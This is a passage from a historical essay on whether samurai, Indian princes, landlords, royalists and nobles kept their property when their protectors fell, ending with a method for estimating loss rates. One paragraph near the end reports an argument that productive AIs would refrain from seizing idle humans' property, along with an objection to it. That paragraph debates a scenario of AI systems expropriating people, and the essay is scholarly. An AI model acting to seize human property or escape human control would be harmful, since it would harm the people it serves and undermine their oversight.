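To compare their value, suppose that each recipient had received a yearly income of constant purchasing power for ever. At 5 percent interest, such an income is worth 21 years' payments, counting one paid immediately. The same interest rate can be applied to what the recipients actually got, after adjusting each payment for prices. I.e., the share received is

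(present value of the real payments made) ÷ (present value of a constant real income for ever).

The following estimates use the price of rice for Japan, since the stipends were originally paid in rice, and consumer prices for India. They assume that a samurai kept his bond until 1906 and include the money he received when the government repaid it.

| Recipient | Period of payment | Approximate share of real value received |
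|---|---|---|
| Samurai with the smallest stipends | 1877–1906 | 60% |
| Samurai with a stipend of 1,000 yen | 1877–1906 | 25% |
| Greatest Japanese lords | 1877–1906 | 15% |
| Indian princes | 1950–1971 | 55% |

These figures are rough, and a higher interest rate would make them all look better because it gives less weight to the distant future. The samurai figures start from the stipends of 1876, but many domains had cut stipends severely after 1868. A samurai who had already lost half his stipend would have received about 30 percent of its original value, even on the best of the standard terms.

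For the princes, inflation did far more damage than the amendment. Indian prices rose by roughly 8 percent a year in the decades after 1971. Even if parliament had kept paying the same number of rupees forever, the princes' share would have risen only from about 55 percent to about 60 percent. A purse fixed in 1950 would now buy less than 1 percent of what it bought then. The princes fought hard for a constitutional guarantee, but linking the purses to prices might have been worth more to them.

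### A fair price or the price of peace

These settlements can be read as fair buyouts, since both governments gave the poorest recipients the best terms and paid for decades. They can also be read as promises that the governments kept only while the recipients could cause trouble. Matsukata more or less admitted to this motive in 1883, when he wrote that a government that simply watched the samurai suffer would not understand "the relationship between peace and rebellion".

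The second reading fits the rice stipends well. The government taxed them in the year it introduced conscription and abolished them three years later, once it had an army that did not depend on samurai. Satsuma's samurai, who were the most dangerous, got the best terms, while those who had volunteered early to give up their stipends got some of the worst.

The samurai's power does not explain the bond payments well. After 1877 they never again threatened the state with a serious revolt, yet the government paid them and the other bondholders for another twenty-nine years. The samurai kept some influence, since Matsukata and many other ministers were samurai, but by then many of the bonds belonged to other people. A samurai could sell his bond to a merchant or put it into a bank, so a default would have hurt the merchants and banks that the government needed to industrialise. It would also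 have made it harder for Japan to borrow abroad.

An Indian prince could not sell his privy purse. When parliament abolished the purses, only about 280 families lost money, and no bank or foreign lender had a reason to defend the payments. Most samurai could not sell their old stipends either, and no bank or foreign lender had a reason to defend those.

The threat of trouble doesn't explain the timing in India. The princes had no armies after 1950, and the government still paid them for more than two decades. Making trouble seems to have put their payments at risk. In 1951 the government withdrew recognition from the Maharaja of Baroda, who had tried to organise his fellow princes, and gave his position to his son. Princes later showed that they could win elections for the opposition. Their supporters in the upper house saved the purses by one vote in September 1970, but the government abolished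 all the purses in 1971.

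## Landlords and the land reforms of the twentieth century

Samurai and princes were small ruling classes whose governments were willing to compensate them. Landlords were far more numerous, and nearly every country had some in 1900. Over the next century, many governments took their land and gave it to the people who farmed it. Land had protected the Fugger foundations from inflation, but it is easy to take because an owner can't hide it or move it abroad.

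### How many countries took land

The political scientist Michael Albertus (2015), in *Latin America in Comparative Perspective*, counts 54 episodes in 45 countries since 1900 in which governments outside Latin America redistributed land. With Latin America included, more than a third of the world's countries had at least one. Davies, Mehlum and colleagues (2022), in *On the Political Economy of Land Reform*, cite his estimate that Latin American governments took and redistributed 128 million hectares between 1930 and 2008, about five times the area of the United Kingdom.

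His later book, *Land Power* (2025), covers two centuries of changes in landownership, which he calls the "Great Reshuffle". The book is about more than the fate of landlords, since it also covers land taken from indigenous Americans, according to *How Land Shapes the Fate of Societies* (2025), a report of a talk he gave, by the Stanford research centre CDDRL.

A larger dataset, from Bhattacharya, Mitra and Ulubasoglu's *The political economy of land reform enactments* (2019), counts 372 major land laws in 165 countries between 1900 and 2010. Some of these laws merged scattered plots or returned collective farms to the heirs of earlier owners, so the dataset doesn't show that all 165 governments took land from landlords. Bhattacharya (2020), in *Land and Macroeconomics*, reports that laws limiting, expropriating or redistributing large holdings cover about a fifth of the country-years in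 the data. A country stays in that category from its first such law onwards, so by 2010 the share of countries in it was probably well above a fifth, which fits Albertus's count.

How often landlords received compensation is harder to establish, because Bhattacharya and his co-authors put takings with and without payment in one category. Bagnall (2025), in *Land Reform and Political Change in the Postcolonial World*, separates them for 101 former colonies and dependent territories between 1945 and 2020. Of these, 83 carried out land reform, with 123 reforms in total. In 37 of the reforms, or 30 percent, the state took land without compensation. The other 86 include both voluntary and compulsory sales, so at most 70 percent of the reforms were compensated takings.

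Calling a reform "compensated" can mislead, because the compensation may lose its value. Bagnall gives South Korea as an example of a compensated reform, while *Landowners and democracy* (Albertus 2017) lists it among the countries where reform destroyed the landed elite. Both descriptions are accurate, since the South Korean government paid landlords in bonds that lost most of their value to inflation during the Korean War.

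Older research on land reform tends to have the opposite bias to the old-fortunes argument. According to *Measuring Land Reform* (2015), another chapter of Albertus's 2015 book, many collections of case studies cover countries selected because they had a major reform. A reader of those collections would conclude that landlords nearly always lose. The same objection applies to the six landlord classes below. All six gave up their land, so they can show how much landlords kept when a reform came but not how often reforms happened.

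### What six landlord classes were left with

Irish landlords got the best terms. By 1903 they had faced two decades of rent strikes, and special courts had twice cut many rents by about a fifth. The Land Act of that year, which followed a conference between landlords and tenants, lent tenants the whole purchase price. Landlords therefore received cash, usually between 18 and 28 times the yearly rent, and the British Treasury added a bonus of 12 percent. At 23 times the rent, an estate that brought in £1,000 a year sold for £25,760 including the bonus. Invested at 3.5 percent, that produced about £900 a year, and the landlord no longer had to pay an agent or collect rent.

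Landlords who refused to sell did worse than those who sold earlier. Republicans burned more than 250 country houses between 1920 and 1923, and in 1923 the new Irish Free State forced the remaining landlords to sell for bonds worth about fifteen times the rent. But even the earlier sellers lost heavily if they invested the proceeds in British government bonds before the First World War.

In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished landlords' ownership by decree, without compensation, the day after they seized power in 1917. By then, nobles had sold about half the land they had held in the 1860s, some of them in a hurry after peasants burned manor houses in 1905. Nobles who sold and moved the money abroad kept it, but those who bought Russian bank shares or government bonds lost them within four months of the decree.

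Land reform in the Soviet zone of Germany was almost as harsh. In September 1945 the authorities took every estate of more than 100 hectares, about 7,000 in all, without payment, and drove many of the families out of their home districts. Germany did not return this land after reunification in 1990. A 1994 law gave the heirs modest payments and let some of them buy land cheaply.

In Estonia, the Baltic German nobility owned more than half the land. Russian emperors had long protected its privileges, and the German army protected it for most of 1918. Both protectors were gone by October 1919, when Estonia's assembly voted to take nearly all the large estates. Parliament did not settle the compensation until 1926, when it granted long-term bonds worth about 3 percent of the land's market value and nothing for forests.

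Under American occupation, Japan passed a land reform law in October 1946 that forced absentee landlords to sell all their farmland, and resident landlords to sell whatever they leased out beyond about one hectare (four in Hokkaido). The government based the price on 1945 values and paid mainly in bonds that ran for up to thirty years. By 1949 wholesale prices were about sixty times as high as in 1945. The sociologist Ronald Dore calculated that the price of a tenth of a hectare of rice land would have bought more than 3,000 packets of cigarettes in 1939, while the government's price bought 13 in 1948. Landlords kept their houses, a small farm and any forest they owned. In 1953 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the price had been just.

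Peru's military governments took more than 22 million acres between 1969 and 1979, a third of the country's farmland. Porzecanski (2016), in *Peru's Selective Default*, explains that they used outdated accounts and tax assessments to value the land at less than a tenth of the market price of irrigated cropland. They paid 15 percent of that value in cash and the rest in 20- to 30-year bonds at 4 to 6 percent interest.

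The new farmers were supposed to pay for their plots in instalments, and a state bank would use the money to pay the bondholders. Most of the farmers fell behind, and in 1979 the government forgave their debts. Inflation of more than 1,000 percent a year then made the bonds worthless, and in the late 1980s the government stopped paying the tiny sums still due.

Landlords went to court over their land reform bonds. In 1996 Peru's congress passed a law to stop courts adjusting the bonds for inflation, but the Constitutional Tribunal struck it down in 2001. No government acted on the ruling, although the economy was growing fast and Peru was repairing its credit with foreign lenders. In 2013 the tribunal again ordered the government to pay, but it let the finance ministry choose a formula that left the bonds nearly worthless.

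By then some of the bonds belonged to foreigners. According to UNCTAD's *Gramercy v. Peru*, the American investment firm Gramercy bought 9,700 of them between 2006 and 2008. It brought a claim under a trade agreement between Peru and the United States. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Change of Trend* (2023) reports that in December 2022 the arbitrators found Peru had breached the agreement's minimum standard of treatment. The award was a small fraction of the claim, according to Hanson's *Gramercy Awarded $100M Of $1.8B Peru Land Bond Claim* (2022), but Gramercy pointed out that Peru had offered it only about $861,000. A Peruvian family that had kept its bonds could not use the agreement, because in Peru it protects only American investors.

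| Landlords | Payment for the land taken | Approximate share of its value |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, under the 1903 Act | Cash and a bonus | 100% |
| Russia, 1917 | None | 0% |
| Estonia, 1919 | Bonds, from 1926 | 3% |
| Soviet zone of Germany, 1945 | None until the 1990s | 0% |
| Japan, from 1946 | Mostly bonds | Less than 1% of the 1939 value |
| Peru, from 1969 | 15% cash, 85% bonds | 3% |

The Peruvian figure is a rough estimate. Owners received 15 percent of the valuation in cash, and the valuation was one-tenth of the land's value, so the cash came to 1.5 percent of that value. Interest paid before the worst inflation perhaps doubled that. The estimate is probably too low for grazing land, which made up much of what the government took and was worth far less than irrigated fields. Not all the owners were ruined, since many built new careers in the cities.

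### From land to bonds

South Korea, Japan and Peru carried out land reform in roughly the same way. Each government limited how much land anyone could own or lease out, and set a price below market value for land above the limit. The government had little cash, and the farmers who received the land had even less, so it paid landlords in low-interest bonds with a fixed face value. Inflation then destroyed the bonds' value. Estonia's landlords lost nearly everything even before inflation, because parliament set the price so low.

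Inflation often followed these reforms because a government that can't afford to pay cash for land usually has large deficits, and many of the reforms came during or just after a war. Farmers who had to pay in instalments also gained from inflation, because it shrank their debts along with the landlords' claims. Landlords who had handed over their land had nothing left to withhold if the government broke its promise.

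In 1953 Taiwan's government paid landlords for their land with bonds repayable in rice or sweet potatoes, which covered 70 percent of the price, and shares of state companies, which covered the other 30 percent. The price was well below the land's market value, but inflation couldn't erode the bonds because they were repaid in crops.

A historian estimating a loss rate has to decide how to count such cases. Suppose an estate is worth 1 million, and the government values it at 400,000. It pays the landlord 100,000 in cash and 300,000 in a bond that pays 5 percent interest a year for twenty years and then repays the principal. Prices rise by 15 percent a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent above inflation, the bond is worth only about 78,000 when the landlord receives it, even if the government makes every payment. A legal history would list him as compensated, and the government's accounts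 would show that he received 40 percent of the estate's value, but the cash and bond together are worth about 18 percent of it.

The best method is to follow the owner rather than the land or the bond. As with the samurai and the princes, the share he recovered is the real value of everything he received divided by the value of what he gave up, which here is the land's market value before anyone expected a reform.

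The historian should count the landlord's loss once, in the year title passed. If she records the transfer as a sale in the history of landlords and the default on the bonds in the history of lenders, the sale will look fair and the default will look like another creditor's loss. She should also leave out anything a later buyer of the bonds recovers, since the families who sold their bonds to Gramercy, for example, got nothing from its award.

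She also has to decide in advance how low a payment must be to count as expropriation. The choice makes no difference to these six classes, because any limit between 10 and 90 percent separates Ireland from the other five. The valuation date matters more. If the land is valued using rents from before the courts began cutting them, some Irish landlords received only about two-thirds of its value, though falling crop prices would have reduced rents anyway.

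In the invented case, the low valuation cost the landlord 600,000, and inflation cost him about 222,000. Peruvian landlords fought over the bonds for decades, but if the valuation was a tenth of the market price, even full payment adjusted for inflation would have left them with a 90 percent loss.

### British estates

British landed families are the survivors people cite most often, and they never faced a general confiscation. Historians can follow them from a list made before their later fortunes were known, because in the 1870s the government published a survey of everyone who owned land. About 7,000 people then owned four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom.

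Cheap American grain had more than halved the price of wheat by the mid-1890s, and English farm rents fell by about a quarter. In 1894 Parliament introduced an estate duty on property left at death. The top rate was 8 percent at first, 40 percent by 1919 and 80 percent by 1949. Farmland was then taxed at a little over half the normal rate, so the largest landowners' heirs owed 44 percent of its value. If an owner died every thirty years and the family did nothing to avoid the duty, it would have been equivalent to losing 1.9 percent of the land's value each year.

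Most families with large estates tried to avoid death duties. An owner who gave his estate to his heir and lived another five years owed nothing on it. The tenth Duke of Devonshire gave his away in 1946 and died in November 1950, a few months before the five years were up. His family had to give up Hardwick Hall, a great deal of land and many works of art, but it kept Chatsworth, its main house. If he had lived a few months longer, people might now cite the family as an example of careful planning.

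The historian F. M. L. Thompson estimated that landowners sold between 6 and 8 million acres from 1918 to 1921, about a quarter of England. John Beckett and Michael Turner later argued that the true figure was much lower. Ownership certainly shifted a great deal over a longer period. Farmers owned about 11 percent of the farmland in England and Wales in 1914 and more than a third by 1927. But a landlord who sold to his tenants at the market price had not lost his fortune, and if he then bought shares, he may have done better than his neighbours who kept their land.

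Country houses are a poor measure of lost fortunes too. Owners demolished at least 1,200 of them in England during the twentieth century, about one in six, or roughly 0.2 percent a year. Some of those families kept their land and moved into a smaller house. Other families lost everything, while their house survived as a school or a hotel.

The state took one kind of landed property from everyone who owned it. Under an Act of 1938, it bought the right to charge mining companies for the coal beneath an estate. It paid £66 million, or fifteen years' income, which was much less than the owners had wanted.

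The geographer Heather Clemenson followed a sample of 500 estates from the late nineteenth century to 1980 and found that large estates lasted much better than small ones, though usually with less land. Their size was recorded before anyone knew which would survive, so the finding is good evidence that size helped. Other traits that surviving estates share are easier to see in hindsight. Several of the richest families owned fields that became central London. Many put estates into trusts, sold outlying farms to buy shares, or opened their houses to paying visitors, but families that failed may have done the same. Running a house as a tourist business is also not passive ownership. Even families that kept all their land fell behind as new industrial fortunes outgrew theirs.

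### Where governments took land and where they did not

Albertus (2015), in *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America*, argues that governments redistribute land when the politicians in power don't depend on landlords for support and no court, legislature or civil service is strong enough to stop them. Rural unrest makes reform more likely still. Outside Latin America, more than 80 percent of land redistributions happened when both conditions held, and most of the rest were minor.

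That percentage proves little by itself, since the same conditions might be just as common in countries that did not redistribute land. So Albertus also compares countries with and without reforms, year by year since 1900, and still finds that redistribution is most frequent where both conditions hold. Peru fits his theory well. In *Explaining Patterns of Redistribution under Autocracy*, he examines all 15,000 expropriations under the country's military rulers and argues that the rulers took land from powerful families outside the government partly to remove potential rivals.

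Bhattacharya and his co-authors seem to disagree, finding that land reforms become more likely when a country moves to democracy. Bagnall's results suggest that both may be right. Democracies more often chose voluntary or compensated reforms, while left-wing governments were more likely to take land without paying. This difference matters a lot to a landlord, provided the compensation keeps its value.

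The clearest comparison comes from occupied Germany. Before 1945, large landowners in the east and west of the country lived under the same national government and property law. The Soviet army then occupied the east and the Western Allies the west. The Soviet authorities broke up estates of more than 100 hectares, while the Western occupiers planned a land reform but carried out little of it. Landowners had no say in where the line between the zones ran, so their skill can't explain much of the difference in who kept their land.

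The Chinese Nationalists did little to redistribute land while they ruled mainland China, where landlords were among their supporters. After retreating to Taiwan in 1949, they forced landlords there to sell. They owed those landlords nothing, and they had just lost a civil war to Communists who promised land to peasants.

Fear of revolution helped bring about reform in Ireland, Estonia and South Korea as well. A government that gives away estates angers a few families and may win over a large part of the population. Albertus estimates that land distribution has directly affected well over a billion people since the Second World War. In Britain, a promise to divide the estates would have won few votes, because by 1901 fewer than one worker in ten was in farming and many tenant farmers were businessmen with employees of their own. In Ireland, by contrast, tenant farmers and their families dominated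 the rural electorate.

Governments seem to have redistributed land even when it made farming less productive. Mitra, Shifa and colleagues (2026), in *Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change*, find that redistribution considerably lowered farm output per hectare, and that repeated redistribution lowered it further. Many twentieth-century landlords may have been right that breaking up their estates would reduce the harvest, but they lost their estates anyway.

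Albertus finds that from the 1970s, landowners who relied on large numbers of farm workers became more willing to accept democracy, especially where neighbouring countries had redistributed land or there was a civil war at home. In return they sought constitutions that protected property and made redistribution difficult, as in El Salvador, Guatemala and South Africa. Peru's 1933 constitution had also made property inviolable and required compensation before the state could take it. That constitution was still in force in 1969, but the generals had already closed the congress.

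## Whether losing a protector explains the losses

Critics of the old-fortunes argument say that owners usually lose their property after they lose their protector. Peru's landlords fit this claim almost perfectly. In October 1968 soldiers overthrew the elected government that had protected the landlords, and nine months later the new rulers began taking their land. To test the claim, we also have to look for owners who kept their property after their protector fell, and for owners who lost it while their protector was still in power.

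### The cases side by side

Each row of this table lists the ruler or state that a well-informed observer would have called the owners' protector at the start. "Open" means the evidence does not settle the question.

| Owners | Start | Years followed | Protector at the start | Did it fall? | Kept title | Real value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English monasteries | 1535 | 5 | The king | No | 2.5% | Open |
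| Oxford and Cambridge colleges | 1546 | 7 | The king | No | 93–100% | Most or all |
| Yorkshire royalists whose estates Parliament put up for sale | 1650 | 20 | The king | Yes, 1649–1660 | 87% of land | Open |
| Nobles of the Eure, in Normandy | 1789 | 38 | The French monarchy | Yes, 1792 | 87% of land | Open |
| Foreign lenders to 91 governments | 1815 | About 200 | Open | Open | Total loss in 3% of defaults | 54% in an average default |
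| Japanese samurai | 1871 | 35 | Their lords | Yes, 1871 | No stipends, but bonds paid in full | 15–60% of the 1876 stipend |
| Shareholders in 23 countries | 1900 | 116 | Their governments | In some countries | 21 markets of 23 | Rose in those 21, with dividends reinvested |
| Irish landlords | 1903 | 19 | The British government | Not until 1922 | Most sold | About 100% |
| Lenders to Britain and the United States | 1913 | 7 | The two governments | No | Nearly 100% | 39% and 55% |
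| Lenders in the other six great powers | 1914 | 36 | Their governments | Yes, in all six | Open | About 1% or less |
| Russian landlords | 1917 | 1 | The tsar | Yes, 1917 | 0% | 0% |
| Estonia's German landlords | 1917 | 9 | The tsar | Yes, 1917 | Almost none | 3% |
| Landlords in Germany's Soviet zone | 1945 | 49 | The German state | Yes, 1945 | 0% | Almost 0% |
| Japanese landlords | 1945 | 5 | The Japanese government | Under occupation from 1945 | Small farms only | Less than 1% |
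| Indian princes | 1947 | 24 | The British Crown | Yes, 1947 | No purses, but most private property | 55% of the purse |
| Peruvian landlords | 1968 | 11 | The elected government | Yes, 1968 | Open | 3% for land taken |

Most of the rows in which a protector fell end in heavy losses, but counting rows cannot show how often losing a protector leads to such losses. The landlords are in the table because their countries had a land reform, and the royalists because Parliament had already seized their estates. Foreign lenders have no clear protector. A London bondholder could hope that the British government would press the borrower, or that the borrower would want to borrow again.

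### Naming the protector in advance

Somebody enforces every property title that still holds, so a historian who starts from a surviving estate can always find a protector for it, and will probably judge that protector powerful because the estate survived. This is why the courtiers Denny and Paget look like protectors of the Cambridge colleges. Many monasteries paid fees to Thomas Cromwell, who was more powerful than either man, but because the monasteries lost their estates, nobody calls him their protector.

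Whether the monasteries support the claim that losing a protector explains the losses also depends on the starting date. An observer in 1530 would have named both the king and the pope as their protectors. The closures then support the claim, because the pope lost his authority in England in 1534. An observer in 1535 could have named only the king, and the closures then count against the claim, because he stayed in power and took the land himself. The claim can never be proved wrong if the only evidence that Henry VIII stopped protecting the monks in 1536 is that he closed their houses.

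The historian therefore has to identify the protector from records made at the start and date its fall by something other than the taking of the property, such as a defeat, a coup or a departure. A change in the protector's interests can also count if other evidence shows it happened before the property was taken. Henry VIII's break with Rome and his need for money both meet this condition, but they threatened the colleges as well.

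### Royalists who bought back their land

Charles I was the obvious protector of the English landowners who fought for him in the Civil War, and Parliament had him beheaded in January 1649. Broad explains in *Contesting the Restoration Land Settlement* that most of these royalists kept their land by paying a fine linked to its value. Parliament sold the estates of those who did not.

Even so, most of this land returned to its old owners. *The Impact of the Sales of Confiscated Land on English Society* (Gentles, 1980) brings together the main studies. In Yorkshire, 61 royalists had 185 estates put up for sale. They regained 67 percent of their land almost at once and 87 percent by 1670. In twelve south-eastern counties, royalists had bought back a quarter of their land by 1660 and eventually recovered at least 70 percent.

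Only the recoveries before 1660 count against the claim, because Charles II returned that year and the royalists regained their protector. The relevant figures are 67 percent and 25 percent. Royalists who recovered their estates could still lose wealth. One who paid £10,000 to get back an estate worth £10,000 had the same title as before but was £10,000 poorer. Lockyer and Gaunt note in *Charles II* that the cost of recovery sometimes led to a family's collapse decades later.

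Parliament was selling the royalists' land to raise money, and so let them buy it back easily. Major-General John Desborough said that Parliament wanted the royalists' "reformation, not their ruin". Parliament also paid their creditors first, and many of these were friends who then held the estate for its old owner. This did not help the Earl of Cleveland, who owed more than £112,000. Almost all his land went to his creditors, and some of them quickly sold it on.

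The people who bought the Crown's own land fared much worse. Most were army officers. They paid with certificates for soldiers' back pay, which they had bought from their men, commonly at 40 to 75 percent below face value. When the republic fell, the Crown took the land back without compensation. The officers lost their protector and their property within months, which fits the claim, although some had already made money from the land. A royal surveyor heard that one colonel had recovered his purchase price by felling the woods and selling corn.

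Ireland had the same restored king, but Catholics' share of the land there fell from three-fifths to one-fifth, according to legalblog.ie's *Restoration in Ireland*, although many of them had fought for the Crown. In England, by contrast, the landowning families of 1660 were essentially those of 1640, as *The restoration land settlement in Ireland* points out. The most likely reason for the difference is that Charles II depended on the Protestant soldiers and investors who now held the Irish land.

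### Moctezuma's heirs

The Aztec emperor Moctezuma II died as a prisoner of the Spanish in 1520, and his empire fell the next year. His heirs had lost their protector completely, but some of their descendants were still drawing pensions in the 1930s.

*Mercedes y privilegios para consolidar un mayorazgo indiano* (Jiménez Abollado, 2011) traces the line of Pedro Moctezuma, the only son to survive the conquest. Pedro petitioned the Spanish kings for about forty years. He received 100 pesos for a single year in 1540, then 500 pesos a year in 1550. In 1567 he received 3,000 gold pesos a year for himself and his heirs forever, paid from the tribute of Indian towns. He also claimed 21 estates that had belonged to his mother's family. He held only six of them when he died in 1570, but Spanish courts later awarded his heirs the rest.

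The Spanish Crown had its own reasons to pay Moctezuma's heirs. In the early years it needed local nobles to administer the Indian towns and supply their labour, and a submissive heir strengthened its claim to Mexico. Chipman (2005), in *Moctezuma's Children*, describes three principal heirs whom Spain recognised as natural monarchs with inalienable rights. In 1612 the grandchildren of Moctezuma's son Pedro signed away every claim to the empire for another 7,000 ducats a year between them, and in 1627 the eldest became a count. They lived in Spain, where they could not lead a revolt in Mexico. Their money often arrived late, and in 1628 the Dutch captured a fleet that was carrying part of it.

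The payments outlasted Spanish rule, which ended in 1821. The pension to the descendants of Moctezuma's daughter Isabel was worth $60,000 to $90,000 a year in today's money, according to the newspaper Deccan Herald. Evening Star's *Montezuma Pensions* (1934) reports that members of Mexico's Congress, who wanted to save money, argued that a coward's descendants did not deserve pensions. The Supreme Court ended the pensions in 1934. The count's title became a dukedom in 1865 and still exists, according to The Eye Huatulco's *Aztec Nobility* (2024).

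The table omits Moctezuma's heirs because they are not a cohort. People remember them because Spain paid them, and a fair test would start from a list of all the Aztec nobles of 1519. Even among people who claimed descent from Moctezuma, some got nothing. In the 1880s José María Lizaula collected documents going back to 1531 to support his claim to a pension, but the Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* records that Mexico's Supreme Court and Treasury dismissed the claim.

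### French nobles and the French Church

French nobles lost their king in 1792 and lived through the Terror, but most kept their land. Bodinier (2007), in *Un acontecimiento en el corazón de la revolución*, estimates that nobles as a class permanently lost only about a tenth of their property. The Church, which owned about 6 percent of the country, lost almost everything.

The revolutionaries took nobles' land mainly from those who fled abroad, and most nobles stayed. The Siècle, a history podcast, puts the number of nobles who emigrated at about 20,000, and *The Oxford Handbook of the French Revolution* puts the whole nobility at around 140,000. If both figures are right, about one noble in seven left.

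Bodinier (1991), in *La noblesse et les biens nationaux dans le departement de l'Eure*, works out the losses for one part of Normandy. Nobles there held at least 125,000 hectares in 1789. The state confiscated about 80,000 hectares of land, nearly all of it theirs, but sold only about 23,000. Families bought some of this back, which cut the nobles' loss to just under 16,000 hectares, or 13 percent. Nobles also bought more than 7,000 hectares of Church and Crown land, so as a class they ended up with only 6 percent less than they had started with. (Bodinier counts Napoleon as a noble here, since he bought an estate in the Eure for Josephine after divorcing her.)

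These averages don't show that some families were ruined. Most of the nobles whose land the state sold never recovered any of it. In 1825 the restored monarchy compensated them with a perpetual annuity, but half of the claimants in the Eure received no more than a few hundred francs a year. The annuity didn't cover their furniture or about ten years of lost rent.

The land figures also leave out feudal dues, the payments that peasants owed their lords. These had brought in substantial income, and the revolutionaries abolished the last of them in 1793 without compensation. A noble who stayed in France could keep his land and still lose this income.

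### Losses while the protector stood

British and American bondholders lost roughly half of their real wealth around the First World War, although neither government fell. A government that borrows from its own citizens is both their protector and their debtor, so it gains when inflation shrinks the debt. This is true even if, as a defender of the claim could say, both governments were fighting to protect their citizens, including bondholders.

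Irish landlords also lost a great deal of land while Britain, their protector, still ruled Ireland. Those who sold under the Act of 1903 typically received about £26 for each pound of yearly rent, while the Free State later paid about £15. The two groups of estates may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that losing British protection reduced the price by about two-fifths. Most landlords had already sold by then, so the loss of protection did not determine whether they would have to give up their land.

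British coal owners and railway shareholders also lost their property to their own government, which paid them for it, though less than they wanted. A protector that stays in power may do more to get owners compensated than to help them keep their property.

### Other explanations

The form of lenders' claims explains more of their losses than the fall of their protector does. In West Germany after 1948, mortgage lenders lost nine-tenths of their claims while landowners kept their land. Both groups had the same protector, so its fall can't explain why landowners did so much better.

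Land is easy to take because it can't be moved, but that also makes it easier to recover. English royalists and French nobles knew where their land was and could bargain with whoever held it. A saver whose money had become worthless had no asset to reclaim and could recover the loss only through an act of parliament.

Visible wealth seems to matter less. Henry VIII's survey of the monasteries made it easier to close them. But the Cambridge colleges and Victorian landowners also appeared on official lists, and neither group suffered a general confiscation.

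The needs of the new ruler explain more of the pattern. Parliament needed cash in the 1650s and was willing to take it from royalists. Spain needed Aztec nobles, and India needed the princes' signatures. The Bolsheviks wanted only land from Russian landlords. This explanation can also become circular if the only sign that a ruler needed certain owners is that he spared them. Desborough's remark and Spain's early reliance on nobles to run Indian towns are better evidence of need. A shortage of revenue can also either hurt or help owners, since it led Henry VIII to take land and Parliament to sell land back.

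Usefulness may also have protected owners, but useless owners have a possible defence too. Assadi, who wrote *The case for AI property rights*, argues in an interview with Filan (*Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*) that productive AIs would spare idle human owners because any of the AIs might become obsolete and lose its own property next. Similarly, he says, the other 49 American states could vote to seize everything in Alaska, but each would then fear for its own property. Filan objects that productive owners could draw a line between themselves and the idle.

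The French National Assembly heard almost the same argument in 1789. Talleyrand, a bishop, proposed taking the Church's land, arguing that the clergy held it only to perform certain services, which the state could pay for instead. The abbé Maury warned the other owners that "our property guarantees yours" and that their turn would come. The Assembly still voted, 568 to 346, to take the land. Less than three years later the state seized the émigrés' land too, so Maury was partly right. But nobles who stayed in France mostly kept their land, and 94 nobles in the Eure had bought land taken from the Church and the Crown, some of them after the monarchy returned. English gentry had done much the same when Henry VIII sold the monasteries. In both countries lay owners drew the kind of line Filan describes, and most of them kept their property.

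### Families that outlast their property

A rich family today may descend from a rich family of the past without having kept any of its property. Alesina, Seror and Yang, in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, studied the grandchildren of China's pre-revolutionary elite. The Communists took the landlords' land around 1950, and the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976 was another attempt to erase the old social differences. Yet the grandchildren earn 16 percent more than people from other families and have over 11 percent more years of schooling. Alesina and colleagues find that families passed on knowledge, skills and values, and that networks of relatives survived the revolutions.

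NBER's *Riches to Rags and Back Again* illustrates the study with Guangyu Huang, whose grandfather was a rich landlord in Guangdong. Huang's father inherited nothing and had no formal education, and Huang collected rubbish as a child. He later founded an electronics company and became one of the richest men in China. The average advantage of 16 percent is much smaller than his, but it is much better evidence because his story is a memorable success picked from a very large group.

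This kind of survival is little comfort to a passive owner. The old titles were worth nothing to the grandchildren, who did better by working. Even if the heirs of European nobles are still very rich, then, their wealth does not show that their property was safe.

The Hohenzollerns, the former royal family of Prussia, kept their name and went on claiming their property for decades. They lost the throne in 1918 and kept large estates under a 1926 agreement with the Prussian state, but they later lost those in the east to the Soviet land reform. The 1994 compensation law excluded anyone who had given the Nazi regime substantial help, and historians argued for years over whether the last crown prince had done so. His great-grandson Georg Friedrich claimed about 1.2 million euros for property in Brandenburg but dropped the case in 2023.

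That left a dispute over roughly 27,000 works of art and other objects. Under a settlement announced in May 2025, most of them go to a charitable foundation and stay in public museums. The family got back no palaces or estates under it. In western Germany, which the Soviet army never reached, the family still owns Hohenzollern Castle jointly with another branch.

### For whom "usually" is right

Two rows of the table come from lists of countries that were not chosen for their revolutions or land reforms. One covers the 23 stock markets of 1900. By 1950, seven of those countries had lost their monarchies: Austria, China, Germany, Italy, Portugal, Russia and Spain. Shareholders lost their whole market in two of the seven and in none of the other sixteen. Losing the old regime clearly raised the risk, but the claim that it usually led to such losses is wrong for shareholders. China, one of the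 two, fits the claim only loosely, since its stock market closed for good 37 years after the last emperor abdicated.

The other list is the eight great powers of 1914. By 1950, six of them had been defeated or had their government overthrown, and domestic lenders in those six lost nearly everything. Lenders in Britain and the United States, whose governments survived, lost less. "Usually" is right for these lenders, though the fall of the state did not always cause their losses. The French franc had already lost about four-fifths of its gold value by 1928, twelve years before the Third Republic fell. The cost of a world war can destroy both a government and the value of its currency.

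Incomes that depended on a government's promise or a legal privilege usually ended too, but sometimes after a long delay. French feudal dues lasted less than a year after the monarchy fell, and samurai stipends lasted five years after the lords lost their domains. The princes' purses ended 24 years after the British left India, and the Moctezuma pensions ended 113 years after Spain lost Mexico.

The evidence suggests that landlords who lost their protector often lost their land, but the outcome depended heavily on who took power next. Communists and foreign occupiers took nearly all of the large estates in the cases above, and Estonia's new parliament did the same to a foreign nobility. England's republicans and France's revolutionaries left most of the old landowners with most of their land. Albertus compared countries with and without reforms and likewise found that governments redistributed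 land most often when they did not depend on landlords.

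## How to estimate the survival rate of passive owners

An owner needs a yearly loss rate to estimate how likely he is to keep his property for the next fifty years. The past losses of lenders, shareholders and landlords aren't enough by themselves. A historian can estimate the rate from the right kind of list, using much the same methods that medical researchers use to work out how long patients survive.

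### From a list of owners to a yearly rate

1. Choose the reference class, the group of past owners to compare with the owner in question.
2. Fix the cohort, using a list made before the outcome.
3. Define a loss before looking at the results. A reasonable rule is that an owner has lost if his title is gone, or if more than half of its real value has gone within ten years.
4. Follow every owner until he loses his property, his ownership ends in some other way or the study stops.
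5. Divide the number of losses by the number of owner-years, the total time during which the people on the list still had property to lose.

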